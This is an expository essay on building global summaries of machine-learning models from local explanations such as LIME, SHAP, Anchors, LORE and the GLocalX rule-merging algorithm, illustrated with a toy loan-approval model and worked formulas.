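# Building global summaries of machine-learning models from local explanations

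## What a local explanation is and what a global summary should do

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as approval or refusal. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people can see their predictions but not the reasoning behind them. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to explain that reasoning. A local explanation describes why a model gave its output for one input, while a global summary concisely describes how the model behaves over the whole range of inputs. Some methods fit a global summary to the model directly. Others explain many predictions one at a time and then combine the explanations, a step called aggregation.

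*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) counts a model as a black box if nobody can follow it or if its owner keeps it secret. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* attributes the difficulty to complexity, since engineers understand the mechanics of neural networks well but still cannot trace how a particular large one arrives at its answers. Most explanation methods get around both secrecy and complexity by feeding the model chosen inputs and working from the outputs.

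Local and global methods differ in how they score the importance of a feature, meaning one recorded property of the input. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a model makes predictions about patients. A global method gives age one fixed score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. A local explanation serves an applicant who wants to know about their own refusal, and a global one serves an auditor who wants to know how the model treats everybody.

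Suppose that a lender uses a toy model with two inputs. Let A be +1 for a long loan and -1 for a short one, and let B be +1 for a salaried applicant and -1 for a self-employed one. All four combinations are equally common. The output is A times B, where +1 means approve and -1 means refuse. The model therefore approves long loans to salaried people and short loans to self-employed people, and refuses everyone else. This is unrealistic, but it makes a useful example because knowing only one input doesn't help us predict the decision. The applicant whose approval we want to explain is salaried and wants a long loan, so A = B = +1.

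### The local linear surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box, either everywhere or only near one input. The best-known local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. It rests on the hope that a model too tangled to describe as a whole is roughly linear close to any one input. The procedure perturbs the input many times, for instance by deleting words from a text, queries the black box on each variant, and fits a linear model to the answers, with more weight on the variants that lie closer to the original. Formally, the explanation of input x is

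$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the black box, G is a class of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed samples:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

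where z′ is the simplified version of z on which the surrogate works (for a text, which words are present), D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The user reads the explanation from the weights of g.

Such explanations can reveal faults that don't show up in test scores. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one post attributed the prediction to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

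For the loan applicant, take the tightest neighbourhood that the example allows: the applicant, plus the two people who differ from the applicant in exactly one fact. The model refuses both of them. A surrogate of the form c + aA + bB has three coefficients and can match three outputs exactly, and the solution is

$$g = -1 + A + B$$

The slope in A is +1. For a self-employed applicant, the same procedure gives a slope in A of -1. In general, the slope in A equals B, and the slope in B equals A. Without the constant term, no pair of slopes fits all three outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear surrogate without a constant, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, include one in the general form that they say covers LIME.

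The answer also depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. If a person who differs in one fact gets weight w, the exponential formula with ordinary straight-line distance gives weight w² to a person who differs in both. Least squares then gives a slope of (1 - w)/(1 + w) for each fact. This is close to 1 when w is small, one third when w is one half, and zero when all four kinds of applicant count equally. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weighting is a heuristic choice. The toy model supports this objection, because the same applicant can get a strong effect of loan length or none, depending on the width of the neighbourhood, which is not part of the model.

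### The Shapley value

An attribution is a number stating how much one feature contributed to one prediction. Lundberg and Lee borrowed a rule for computing attributions from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. In their version the features are the players. Before we know anything about an input, our best guess at the output is the model's average output, which they call the base value. Now reveal the features one at a time and record how far the expected output moves at each step. The movement depends on the order, so average it over all orders. The result is the SHAP value of feature i:

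$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's expected output given x's values for the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of F in which exactly the features in S come before i.

SHAP values have a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: together with the base value they sum to the prediction,

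$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = E[f(z)]$$

Shapley values also satisfy two further properties. Missingness requires that an absent feature get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. Among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature, only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties. This theorem is weaker than it sounds because it takes v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that somebody must first decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and that this decision has consequences.

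In the loan example, the base value is 0, since half of all applicants get +1 and half get -1. If we reveal A first, we know only that the loan is long and still expect 0, so A gets 0. Revealing B then raises the expectation to 1, so B gets 1. If we reveal B first, A gets 1 and B gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. For any applicant, both SHAP values equal AB/2, and they sum to AB, as required.

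The attributions change if absence is defined differently. Suppose an absent feature takes its value from a reference applicant, who is self-employed, wants a short loan, and is also approved by the model. Revealing A first moves the output from +1 to -1, and revealing B then moves it back to +1. A gets -2 in this order and +2 in the other, which average to zero, and the same is true of B. The model and the applicant are unchanged and the arithmetic is right in both versions, but the first compares the applicant with the average and the second with a particular person. SHAP values, as Lundberg and Lee define them, use the average.

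The slope of 1 and the SHAP value of one half do not conflict either. The slope is the rate at which the output would change with the applicant's loan, while the SHAP value is the loan's share of the gap between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a single number per feature combines the feature's own effect with its interactions. In the loan example, each SHAP value of one half comes entirely from interaction, but a reader can't tell this from the number alone.

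### The local decision rule

An explanation can also be an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) turned to rules in *Anchors* because of a weakness in their earlier method, LIME. A linear explanation holds near the input, but the user cannot tell how near. For example, when LIME explains a sentiment model's prediction for a sentence containing "not bad", it gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader may wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in a sentence containing "not good".

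An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input, that nearly fixes the prediction: while the conditions hold, changes to the rest of the input hardly ever alter the output. Two quantities describe it:

$$\mathrm{prec}(R) = E_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid R)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(R) = E_{z \sim D}\bigl[R(z)\bigr]$$

R(z) is 1 when input z meets every condition of the rule and 0 otherwise, and D is the distribution from which the method draws its perturbed inputs. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the rule that keep the same prediction, and coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the rule. The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision, with high probability, passes a threshold (0.95 in the paper's examples). It starts from the empty rule and adds the most promising condition at each step, querying the model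 only as often as needed to tell the candidates apart. For a model trained on data from the Lending Club website, one anchor had a single condition, a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or lower, which leads to the prediction "bad loan".

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) derives its rule from a small decision tree trained on variants of the input (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018, *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*). It generates the variants with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the fittest over several generations. One run favours variants that are close to the input and get the same output from the black box, and another favours close variants that get the opposite output. The resulting sample is dense around the decision boundary, where the black box's output changes. The path that the input follows through the tree becomes the rule. The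 tree also yields counterfactual rules, which describe the fewest changes that would reverse the decision. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000 and is refused. The rule is that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000 are denied. The decision would be reversed if the applicant were over 25 and asked for no more than 5,000, or had a clerk's job and a car.

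The anchor that explains the approval of the salaried applicant with the long loan must name both features. The empty rule, "long loan" alone and "salaried" alone each have a precision of one half. Only "long loan and salaried" reaches a precision of 1, and its coverage is one quarter. A LORE tree that has split on both features gives the same rule, along with two counterfactuals in which the model refuses the applicant. In one, the applicant is self-employed and still wants a long loan, and in the other, the applicant is still salaried but wants a short loan.

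### Right in one place

Each form of explanation gives the following for the four kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Output | Surrogate slopes in A, B | SHAP values of A, B | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long loan, salaried | +1 | +1, +1 | +½, +½ | long and salaried → approve |
| Long loan, self-employed | -1 | -1, +1 | -½, -½ | long and self-employed → refuse |
| Short loan, salaried | -1 | +1, -1 | -½, -½ | short and salaried → refuse |
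| Short loan, self-employed | +1 | -1, -1 | +½, +½ | short and self-employed → approve |

Every entry is correct for its own row. The surrogate in the top row reproduces the model's outputs for the applicant and both neighbours, the SHAP values sum to the prediction, and the rule has no exceptions.

An explanation of one row can mislead when it is read as a description of the whole model. The top-row surrogate, -1 + A + B, gives -3 for a self-employed applicant with a short loan, but the model approves that applicant. The top row's SHAP values suggest that a long loan helps, but a long loan has a SHAP value of -½ for self-employed applicants. The top and bottom rows have identical SHAP values although the applicants have nothing in common, so a reader cannot tell from the values alone which applicant they explain. The rule does not mislead, but it applies to only a quarter of the applicants.

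### Fidelity, coverage and size

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the black box's outputs. An explanation with low fidelity is useless however readable it is, because it describes some other model. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) treats fidelity as a precondition of trust and LIME's loss term as a measure of infidelity. A fidelity figure means little until we know which inputs it was computed on. Guidotti and colleagues report several for LORE. One compares the local tree with the black box on the whole generated neighbourhood, another only on the part of the neighbourhood that the rule covers, and a third, called hit, only on the input being explained. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, these averaged 0.988, 0.920 and 0.925 respectively. The local tree therefore disagreed with the black box about the applicant being explained in about one case in thirteen,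 even though its average score on the neighbourhood was nearly perfect.

Fidelity is distinct from accuracy, which is agreement with what actually happened (the true labels). *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) measures both. One of its black boxes, a random forest (a model that pools many decision trees) trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, correctly predicted the outcome for 54.8% of held-out defendants. A summary that copied this forest perfectly would have a fidelity of 1 but would still be wrong about nearly half of the people. A summary can also have high accuracy and low fidelity. In the loan example, suppose that salaried applicants always repay and self-employed applicants never do. The summary "approve the salaried" is then 100% accurate but agrees with the model only half the time, so anyone who wants to find out what the model is doing should reject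 it.

Readers use explanations to guess what the model will do next, and so the more demanding test is generalised fidelity: fidelity on inputs that played no part in building the explanation. This requires some way of choosing an explanation for a new input. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, borrow the explanation of the closest training example. Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, simulate a user who picks, for each test input, the explanation most likely to apply, and then compare its outputs with the model's in the neighbourhood of that input. (They call one of their scores "accuracy", but it counts agreement with the black box's labels and so is a kind of fidelity.)

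Picking the right explanation is easy only when each one comes with a region, the part of the input space where it is said to hold. Coverage is the set of inputs that fall in the region, or their share of all inputs; authors use the word for both. For Setzu and colleagues, a rule covers a record if the record meets all its conditions, so a rule's region has a sharp boundary that anyone can check. Gao and colleagues allow soft boundaries, where an explanation applies to an input with some probability. LIME's weights decrease with distance and define no boundary. The loan surrogate has perfect fidelity on three of the four kinds of applicant. If we extend it to all four and read any negative value as a refusal, it still matches the model's decision 75% of the time, but it approves only salaried people with long loans and misses half of the approvals.

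The remaining quantity is size. Setzu and colleagues count the rules in a summary and average the number of conditions per rule, while Gao and colleagues fix in advance the number of explanations that a user has time to read. Without a limit on size, a summary could achieve perfect fidelity by listing every input with its output, which would not explain the model.

A global summary should match the model on new inputs, be short enough to read, and show which inputs each part applies to. Opinions differ on what else it needs. Pedreschi and colleagues also want it to consist of logical rules, and Setzu and colleagues dismiss combined importance scores as "just a set of numbers" that cannot stand in for the black box. This standard seems about right for an auditor who has to predict decisions, but too strict for a doctor who wants to know which measurements drive a model's estimate of risk.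 Two rules and a default fully summarize the loan model: approve long loans to the salaried, approve short loans to the self-employed, and refuse all others.

Several methods can produce a global summary. Merging joins similar local rules step by step into a smaller, more general set, as Setzu and colleagues' algorithm GLocalX does. Averaging combines the attributions from many predictions, feature by feature. Lundberg and colleagues take a similar approach to build importance scores and plots from SHAP values. Selecting keeps a few local explanations to represent the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues do this for LIME with an optimisation that favours non-redundant choices. Learning groups, the approach of Gao and colleagues, fits a limited number of explanations and their regions at the same time. Direct learning skips local explanations and trains a readable model on the black box's predictions,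 as the older algorithm Trepan does with a single decision tree.

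## The argument for explaining locally first

An auditor could fit a readable model directly to the black box's outputs, so starting with local explanations needs a justification. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019) offer one in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*, a five-page position paper from the Blue Sky track of AAAI, a large AI conference. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment.

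Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish two settings. In explanation by design, a data scientist builds a model from training data and delivers an explanation along with it. She may still use a deep neural network or any other unreadable model, and the explanation gives her another check besides the usual accuracy tests. In black box explanation, someone has to explain a model that other people built, without access to its training data or internals. Pedreschi and colleagues assume that this person can query the model, or that people who received its decisions will share them. Their 2018 preprint mentions harder cases, in which an auditor may have only a fixed sample of decisions or may know only some of the features that the model uses.

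In either setting, they want four things from an explanation framework. It should work with any black box (model-agnostic). It should express explanations in logic, so that people with different expertise can understand and reason with them. It should explain both single decisions and the whole model, and it should have high fidelity. They believe no existing method did all of this. LIME and their own LORE explain single decisions but provide no stand-in for the whole model. They say global rules learned directly from the black box's decisions are often too crude to be accurate or too complex to read.

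The case for explaining locally first depends heavily on this complaint about direct learning, because a short and faithful set of directly learned rules would satisfy all four requirements. The paper gives no figures to support the complaint. Even if it is fair, merged local rules face the same trade-off between fidelity and size, so their advantage must come from something else. The authors argue for that advantage from three premises.

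### Three premises and a procedure

1. **Logic.** Explanations should take a form as close as possible to the language of reasoning, which is logic. The options run from simple if-then rules to causal and counterfactual ones.
2. **Locality.** The decision boundary may be arbitrarily complex over the whole training set, but near each data point "there is a high chance that the decision boundary is clear and simple". A readable explanation can then probably approximate it accurately.
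3. **Composition.** There is a high chance that "similar data points admit similar explanations", and similar explanations can probably be combined into slightly more general ones.

Guidotti and colleagues had already given the locality premise as the rationale for LORE, LIME and Anchors. The composition premise, which turns a local method into a route to a global summary, became weaker between versions. In the 2018 preprint, similar explanations combine into a global explanation of the black box, while in the 2019 paper they combine only into "slightly more general" ones, so reaching a global explanation now takes many small steps.

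These premises justify a two-step procedure. The local step uses the black box to label many variants of each available example, then derives an explanation from those labels, perhaps with a counterfactual. The local-to-global step starts with all the local explanations and repeatedly merges similar ones, aiming for both simplicity and fidelity. An auditor can apply the procedure to someone else's black box only if they can query it without limit.

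Pedreschi and colleagues spelled out one version of the second step in 2018. It needs a distance between explanations, running from 0 (identical) to 1 (disjoint), and a merge function that returns a minimal explanation subsuming both inputs. The algorithm replaces the two closest explanations with their merger and repeats until only one is left. The mergers form a tree called a dendrogram. Cutting the tree higher leaves fewer, more general explanations, and the algorithm picks the cut with the best combined score for fidelity and size.

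### Can every explanation be a rule?

The case for rules is good when the data are tables of meaningful features. In the loan example, the rule includes both loan length and employment, whereas the two SHAP values of one half don't show that the features matter only in combination. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, also prefer rules because additive scores are poorly suited to models with interactions.

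Pedreschi and colleagues concede in both papers that simple rules may not be enough. The 2018 preprint therefore lists richer languages, including rules that constrain several features jointly, such as "credit balance plus savings balance is below 200", and rules with adjustable parameters. These describe more models but are harder to work with. A computer can quickly check whether one set of linear constraints follows from another, but this becomes co-NP-hard once the constraints contain parameters, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

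Images and text are harder still, because a condition on one pixel means nothing to a reader. Pedreschi and colleagues suggested running an annotation tool first and writing rules about the concepts it finds. TagMe, for example, links keywords in a text to Wikipedia concepts. A similar tool for images might yield the rule that a large white area behind an animal leads the model to output "wolf". They anticipated the objection that this explains one black box with another, and replied that explanation always translates something complex into simpler terms that people understand or at least trust.

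That reply works only if the annotator has a word for whatever the model is using. If a classifier relies on a texture that the annotator cannot name, no rule written in the annotator's vocabulary will include it. Even after building a rule-merging algorithm with colleagues, Setzu still listed text and images as challenges in *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*. Text is sparse and its tokens are hard to merge, and image models use complex, entangled internal representations.

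Scores are more tractable. A rule normally leads to one class, but Amoukou and Brunel allow it to lead to a number within a tolerance. For an input x with output y and a set S of its features, they compute

$$\mathrm{SDP}_S(y; x, t) = P\bigl((Y - y)^2 \le t \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr)$$

This is the probability that the output Y stays close to y when we fix only the features in S. The method finds a smallest set S that makes this probability high enough, then the largest box of values around x in which it stays high. The result is a rule such as "applicants in this box almost always score within 5 points of 70". This works, but the rules are not always a compact description of the model. If a score rises evenly with income from 0 to 100, we need ten such rules to approximate what one short equation would describe exactly.

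### The overfitting defence

The framework's defense of both locality and composition is a single argument about overfitting. If complex boundaries surround every training point, or if any two points have very different explanations, the model has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its training data and will do badly on new cases. The framework covers only high-quality models, so it doesn't need to account for such models.

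This is weaker than the locality premise, which requires a simple boundary around most points. It excludes a model whose boundary is complex around all points, but not one whose boundary is complex around 40% of them.

A boundary can also be complicated because the real relationship is complicated. Suppose that repayment in the loan example depends on A times B. The model then makes no mistakes on new applicants, so it hasn't overfitted. Yet changing either fact about an applicant reverses the decision, and the slope in A changes sign between salaried and self-employed applicants. A defender of this argument could fairly answer that two people who differ in one of only two recorded facts are not very similar.

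That answer is not available against a construction by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider functions that stay very close to a straight line but wiggle steeply around it. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(10000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 100\cos(10000x)$$

The output of f never differs from x by more than 0.01, so f predicts almost as well as the line does. But the slope of f swings between -99 and 101 over a distance of about 0.0003, so a model can generalise well and still have very different slopes at neighbouring points. A rule about whether f exceeds 0.5 is much more stable, because the wiggles can change that decision only when x is within 0.01 of 0.5. The overfitting defence is therefore more convincing for rules about decisions than for explanations made of slopes.

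### How much explanations change between neighbours

There was already evidence on the composition premise when the position paper came out, though the paper doesn't cite it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how fast an explanation can change as the input moves:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

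Here e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and ε limits how far away the neighbour x′ may be. A high value means that some close neighbour has a very different explanation. On a synthetic dataset, LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. Adding random noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed the classifier's confidence but dramatically changed LIME's explanation. The researchers also searched for the worst case on a photograph of a bull mastiff. The altered photograph looked the same and the model's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but a map of the pixels that mattered most changed markedly. Because this was a worst-case search, the result doesn't show what usually happens.

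Perhaps the explanation should change if the model itself behaves erratically. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think this depends on the purpose, since somebody debugging a model wants to see its quirks, but somebody studying the underlying phenomenon needs explanations that are steadier than the model. Differences between neighbours' explanations are a problem for aggregation whether they come from the model or from the explanation method. In the first case, composition fails for the model itself, and in the second, it fails for the explanations that the merge step receives.

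Later researchers have disputed how to measure this instability. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) report Agarwal and colleagues' objection that the 2018 measure implicitly assumes the model treats close inputs alike. Agarwal and colleagues also compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects more broadly that existing tests with small perturbations do not accurately reflect how robust an attribution method is, and proposes a measure based on similarity of outputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) keeps the small perturbations but draws them at random instead of searching for the worst one. These disputes make it hard to measure instability with a single number, but none of them shows that neighbouring inputs usually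 get similar explanations.

Some of the instability comes from the explanation methods. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares three explainers on two simple models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME was the least robust, even though its explanations were the most accurate. Because the explainers were applied to the same models, overfitting can't account for the difference between them. Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on the same inputs and counted how many of the top-ranked features kept a reliable order. With random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on every input tested from two datasets, and on 74% and 96% of inputs from two others. Variation between runs differs from variation between neighbours but adds to it, since two neighbours can get different LIME explanations by chance.

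Most of this research concerns attributions, whereas Pedreschi and colleagues want to merge rules, which are not necessarily more stable. Amoukou and Brunel, who propose a rival method, call Anchors unstable and say that it tends to use more features than it needs. Its search is heuristic and may miss the shortest rule. An anchor also has to hold only on average over its region, so the region can contain parts where the model usually decides otherwise. Amoukou and Brunel's rules must keep the prediction likely at every point in the region. If two neighbours get different rules only because the search went differently, the composition premise could be true of the model and still fail in practice.

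Stability is also easy to get in the wrong way. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) contains a proof that the explanations from SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, and from a continuous variant of LIME change at a rate of at most

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where the numerator is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Doubling the width halves the limit, but it also makes the explanation less local. In the loan example, giving all four kinds of applicant equal weight makes every slope zero. The explanations are then identical for everybody and useless. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats it as established that fidelity and stability are distinct, and this is an extreme case of the difference.

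### What one explanation reveals about other inputs

Merging local explanations makes sense only if an explanation of one input gives us information about others. Günther and colleagues study when it does. Suppose we know a model's function class, such as decision trees, and have seen one prediction. Many functions in the class agree with that prediction. The explanation is informative if the functions that also agree with the explanation form a strictly less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels.

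SHAP values, as most software computes them, are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Neither are rules with exceptions, such as an anchor with a precision of 0.95. A deep enough tree can fit almost any behaviour into tiny leaves without changing the explanation. Both become informative if we know a limit on the tree's depth. A rule without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if it covers a positive share of inputs, because it fixes the decision throughout its region. Slopes also help if the model's steepness has a known limit and the slopes are guaranteed to vary only slowly within a stated radius.

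The overfitting defence makes simplicity near a point plausible, but these theorems show that it supplies no radius or limit on complexity that a reader could rely on. Günther and colleagues add that a collection of uninformative explanations stays uninformative however large it grows. The local-first procedure remains viable because its merge step also compares candidate summaries with the black box's outputs, which carry information of their own. The results also describe very large classes of functions, and a particular trained forest may be far better behaved than the worst tree in its class. The theorems are still a reason to merge rules with clear regions rather than bare attributions.

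### Similar explanations can merge into a false one

The composition premise is that similar inputs have similar explanations, and that similar explanations combine into a more general one. Even if both claims are true, the general explanation may be wrong about the model.

An example in the 2018 preprint by Pedreschi and colleagues shows how. One rule refuses credit if the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance is at most 300. Another refuses it if the credit balance is at most 300 and the checking balance is at most 200. The authors merge them into a rule with a parameter a:

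$$\text{credit} \le a, \quad \text{checking} \le 500 - a, \quad 200 \le a \le 300 \;\rightarrow\; \text{refuse}$$

Neither original rule covers an applicant with 250 in each account, but the merged rule does, with a = 250. The black box could approve this applicant without contradicting either original rule. The paper suggests that the parameter could reveal a hidden feature that the model uses, so the merged rule may reflect something real. But it may also predict a refusal that the model would not make, and only querying the black box can settle the question.

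The possible damage here is small. If balances start at zero and are spread evenly, the newly covered area is a triangle that makes up about 6% of the merged rule's coverage. In *The AI Black Box Explanation Problem*, Guidotti, Monreale and Pedreschi describe a partial safeguard, which is to measure the similarity of two rules by how far the sets of records they cover overlap. But small errors can add up over many mergers, and in a chain of rules where each resembles the next, the first and last may have little in common. Checking fidelity after each merger helps where there are records to check. In a region with no records, a false merger doesn't lower the fidelity score, so someone has to generate inputs there and query the model.

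### What the paper left to be built

The 2018 preprint included a small trial that Pedreschi and colleagues left out of the 2019 paper. They trained a random forest on COMPAS data covering more than 10,000 defendants and generated local rules for its decisions. Merging reduced roughly 600 LORE rules to about 50. They say the merged rules have fidelity comparable to that of the full collection and of a directly learned decision tree, but they give no fidelity figures and describe their design choices as a first cut.

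Causal explanation was the most ambitious work that remained. Machine-learning models learn statistical associations, on the assumption that new cases will come from the same distribution as the old ones. Pedreschi and colleagues want explanations that also support what-if questions under changing conditions. They propose using causal discovery, which reconstructs plausible graphs of cause and effect from data, to make explanations more informative, and causal inference to guide the queries to the black box. Ordinary queries show how changing an input affects the output, but they can't show what would happen if a refused applicant took a job, because her income and savings would change as well.

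The programme also called for a way to query a finished summary, for example about why a model rejects applicants from a particular group. It included trials in health care, tax fraud and car insurance, and a public platform where people could contribute decisions they had received and judge whether the explanations made sense to them. The most immediate gap was the merge step, which the authors had described only in outline. Setzu and colleagues later worked it out in GLocalX.

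## Merging local rules into a global rule set

An auditor who explains every record in a dataset with LORE ends up with about as many rules as records. The quickest way to shorten the list is to throw most of it away, and Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations with Local Scoring*, tried that before they built GLocalX. They gave each rule a rule relevance score:

$$\mathrm{rrs} = \alpha_1 c + \alpha_2 s + \alpha_3 a + \alpha_4 \tilde{c} + \alpha_5 \tilde{a}$$

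The term c is the rule's coverage, s reflects the average distance between the records it covers, and a is high if few other rules cover those records. The terms with a tilde count only records where the rule agrees with the black box, and the user sets the weights α. The method discards every rule whose score falls below a chosen percentile. It then predicts the output for a record using the most accurate remaining rule that covers it.

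On most of the four datasets, fidelity rose as the researchers discarded more rules, which suggests that many local rules lower fidelity when applied to inputs other than the one they were built to explain. When the researchers scored rules by fidelity alone, coverage fell steeply once they had discarded somewhere between half and four fifths of the rules. Fidelity did not fall with it, because the method returned the most common output for records that no rule covered, and this was often right. A summary can therefore have high fidelity while explaining few decisions. All these figures come from the same records that supplied the local rules, so they don't measure generalised fidelity.

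Discarding rules does not make the remaining ones more general, so if every local rule includes some accidental condition, every rule that is kept does too. GLocalX rewrites the rules instead.

### The merging loop

Setzu and colleagues call a set of rules a theory. GLocalX starts with one theory for each explained record, containing only that record's rule, and then repeats four steps:

1. Rank all pairs of theories by similarity.
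2. Draw a random batch of records (128 in the experiments).
3. Merge the most similar pair, using the batch to see which rules agree and which conflict.
4. Keep the merged theory if it scores at least as well on fidelity and simplicity as the two theories side by side. Otherwise try the next pair.

The loop ends when only one theory remains or no pair passes the test in step 4. A final filter then removes the rules with the lowest fidelity.

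The similarity of two theories is the Jaccard index of their coverage, which is the number of records that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers:

$$\mathrm{sim}(E_i, E_j) = \frac{|\mathrm{cov}(E_i) \cap \mathrm{cov}(E_j)|}{|\mathrm{cov}(E_i) \cup \mathrm{cov}(E_j)|}$$

Suppose the lender in the loan example also records age, ages are evenly spread from 20 to 60, and the model ignores them. A tree fitted to a small neighbourhood may still pick up an age condition by chance. One applicant's rule might approve long loans to salaried people aged 30 or over, and another's might approve long loans to salaried people under 40. Together the rules cover the whole 40-year range, and they share the ten years from 30 to 40, so their similarity is 10/40, or 0.25. The index compares coverage, so two rules with entirely different conditions still count as similar if they pick out the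 same people.

### Joining rules that agree

For each record in the batch, GLocalX collects the rules from both theories that cover it. It joins rules with the same outcome and cuts rules with different outcomes.

The join works on one feature at a time. Write P and Q for the two rules, and P<sub>i</sub> and Q<sub>i</sub> for the values of feature i that each rule allows. The joined rule allows

$$P_i + Q_i = \begin{cases} P_i \cup Q_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ [\min(P_i \cup Q_i),\ \max(P_i \cup Q_i)) & \text{if they do not overlap} \\ \text{any value} & \text{if either rule has no condition on } i \end{cases}$$

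For the two loan rules with age conditions, the join allows every age from 20 to 60, so the age condition disappears. The merged rule, "long and salaried → approve", is true of the model. In cases like this, merging removes a condition that was only an artifact of the local explanation, without losing any information about the model.

In the paper's example, one rule denies a loan to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another denies it to anyone aged 40 or over. Only the first rule has a job condition, so the join drops that condition and returns "40 or over → deny". This is safe because the first rule is a special case of the second.

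The same paper also gives a riskier example, in which one rule denies loans to office clerks aged 50 or over and the other denies loans to office clerks aged 40 or over who ask for more than 5,000. Under the formula, the join keeps the job condition, which both rules share, and drops the amount, giving "office clerk, 40 or over → deny". (Setzu and colleagues print the result as "40 or over → deny", which contradicts their formula.) The joined rule denies a 45-year-old clerk who asks for 3,000. Neither original rule covered that clerk, so the joined rule may be wrong about the model's decision.

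GLocalX could avoid the risk by merging two rules only when one logically contains the other. Setzu and colleagues reject this because every surviving rule would be one of the original local rules, so the summary would be as local as its inputs. In his slides, Setzu adds the practical reason that classic methods for generalising logical rules produced very few mergers and less accurate models.

### Cutting rules that disagree

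When two rules cover the same record but predict different outputs, GLocalX leaves the one with higher fidelity alone and shrinks the other. If P is the better rule, the weaker rule Q keeps, on each feature that it constrains,

$$Q_i \setminus P_i$$

that is, the values that Q allowed and P does not. The published formula has Q<sub>i</sub> \ Q<sub>i</sub>, which is always empty, but the worked examples make the intention clear. In Setzu's slides, cutting the age range 30 to 40 out of the range 20 to 35 leaves 20 to 30.

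The paper's example has these two rules, of which the first has higher fidelity:

- aged 25 or over, unemployed, asking for at least 10,000 → deny
- aged 20 or over, manager, asking for more than 8,000 → accept

The cut leaves the first rule unchanged and turns the second into "aged 20 to 25, manager, asking for 8,000 to 10,000 → accept". The example is flawed because nobody is both unemployed and a manager. The rules never cover the same record, so GLocalX would not need to cut them.

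If we ignore the job conditions, the rules conflict, and the cut removes far more than the conflict. For example, the denial rule doesn't cover a 22-year-old who asks for 12,000, because they are under 25, but the shrunken acceptance rule no longer covers them either. Suppose that ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60 and amounts from 8,000 to 20,000. The acceptance rule originally covered everybody, including the roughly 27% of people outside the denial rule. After the cut, it covers about 2% of people. The undisputed region is L-shaped, so a single rule with one range per feature can't describe it. Other rules, or the default, must cover the remaining cases.

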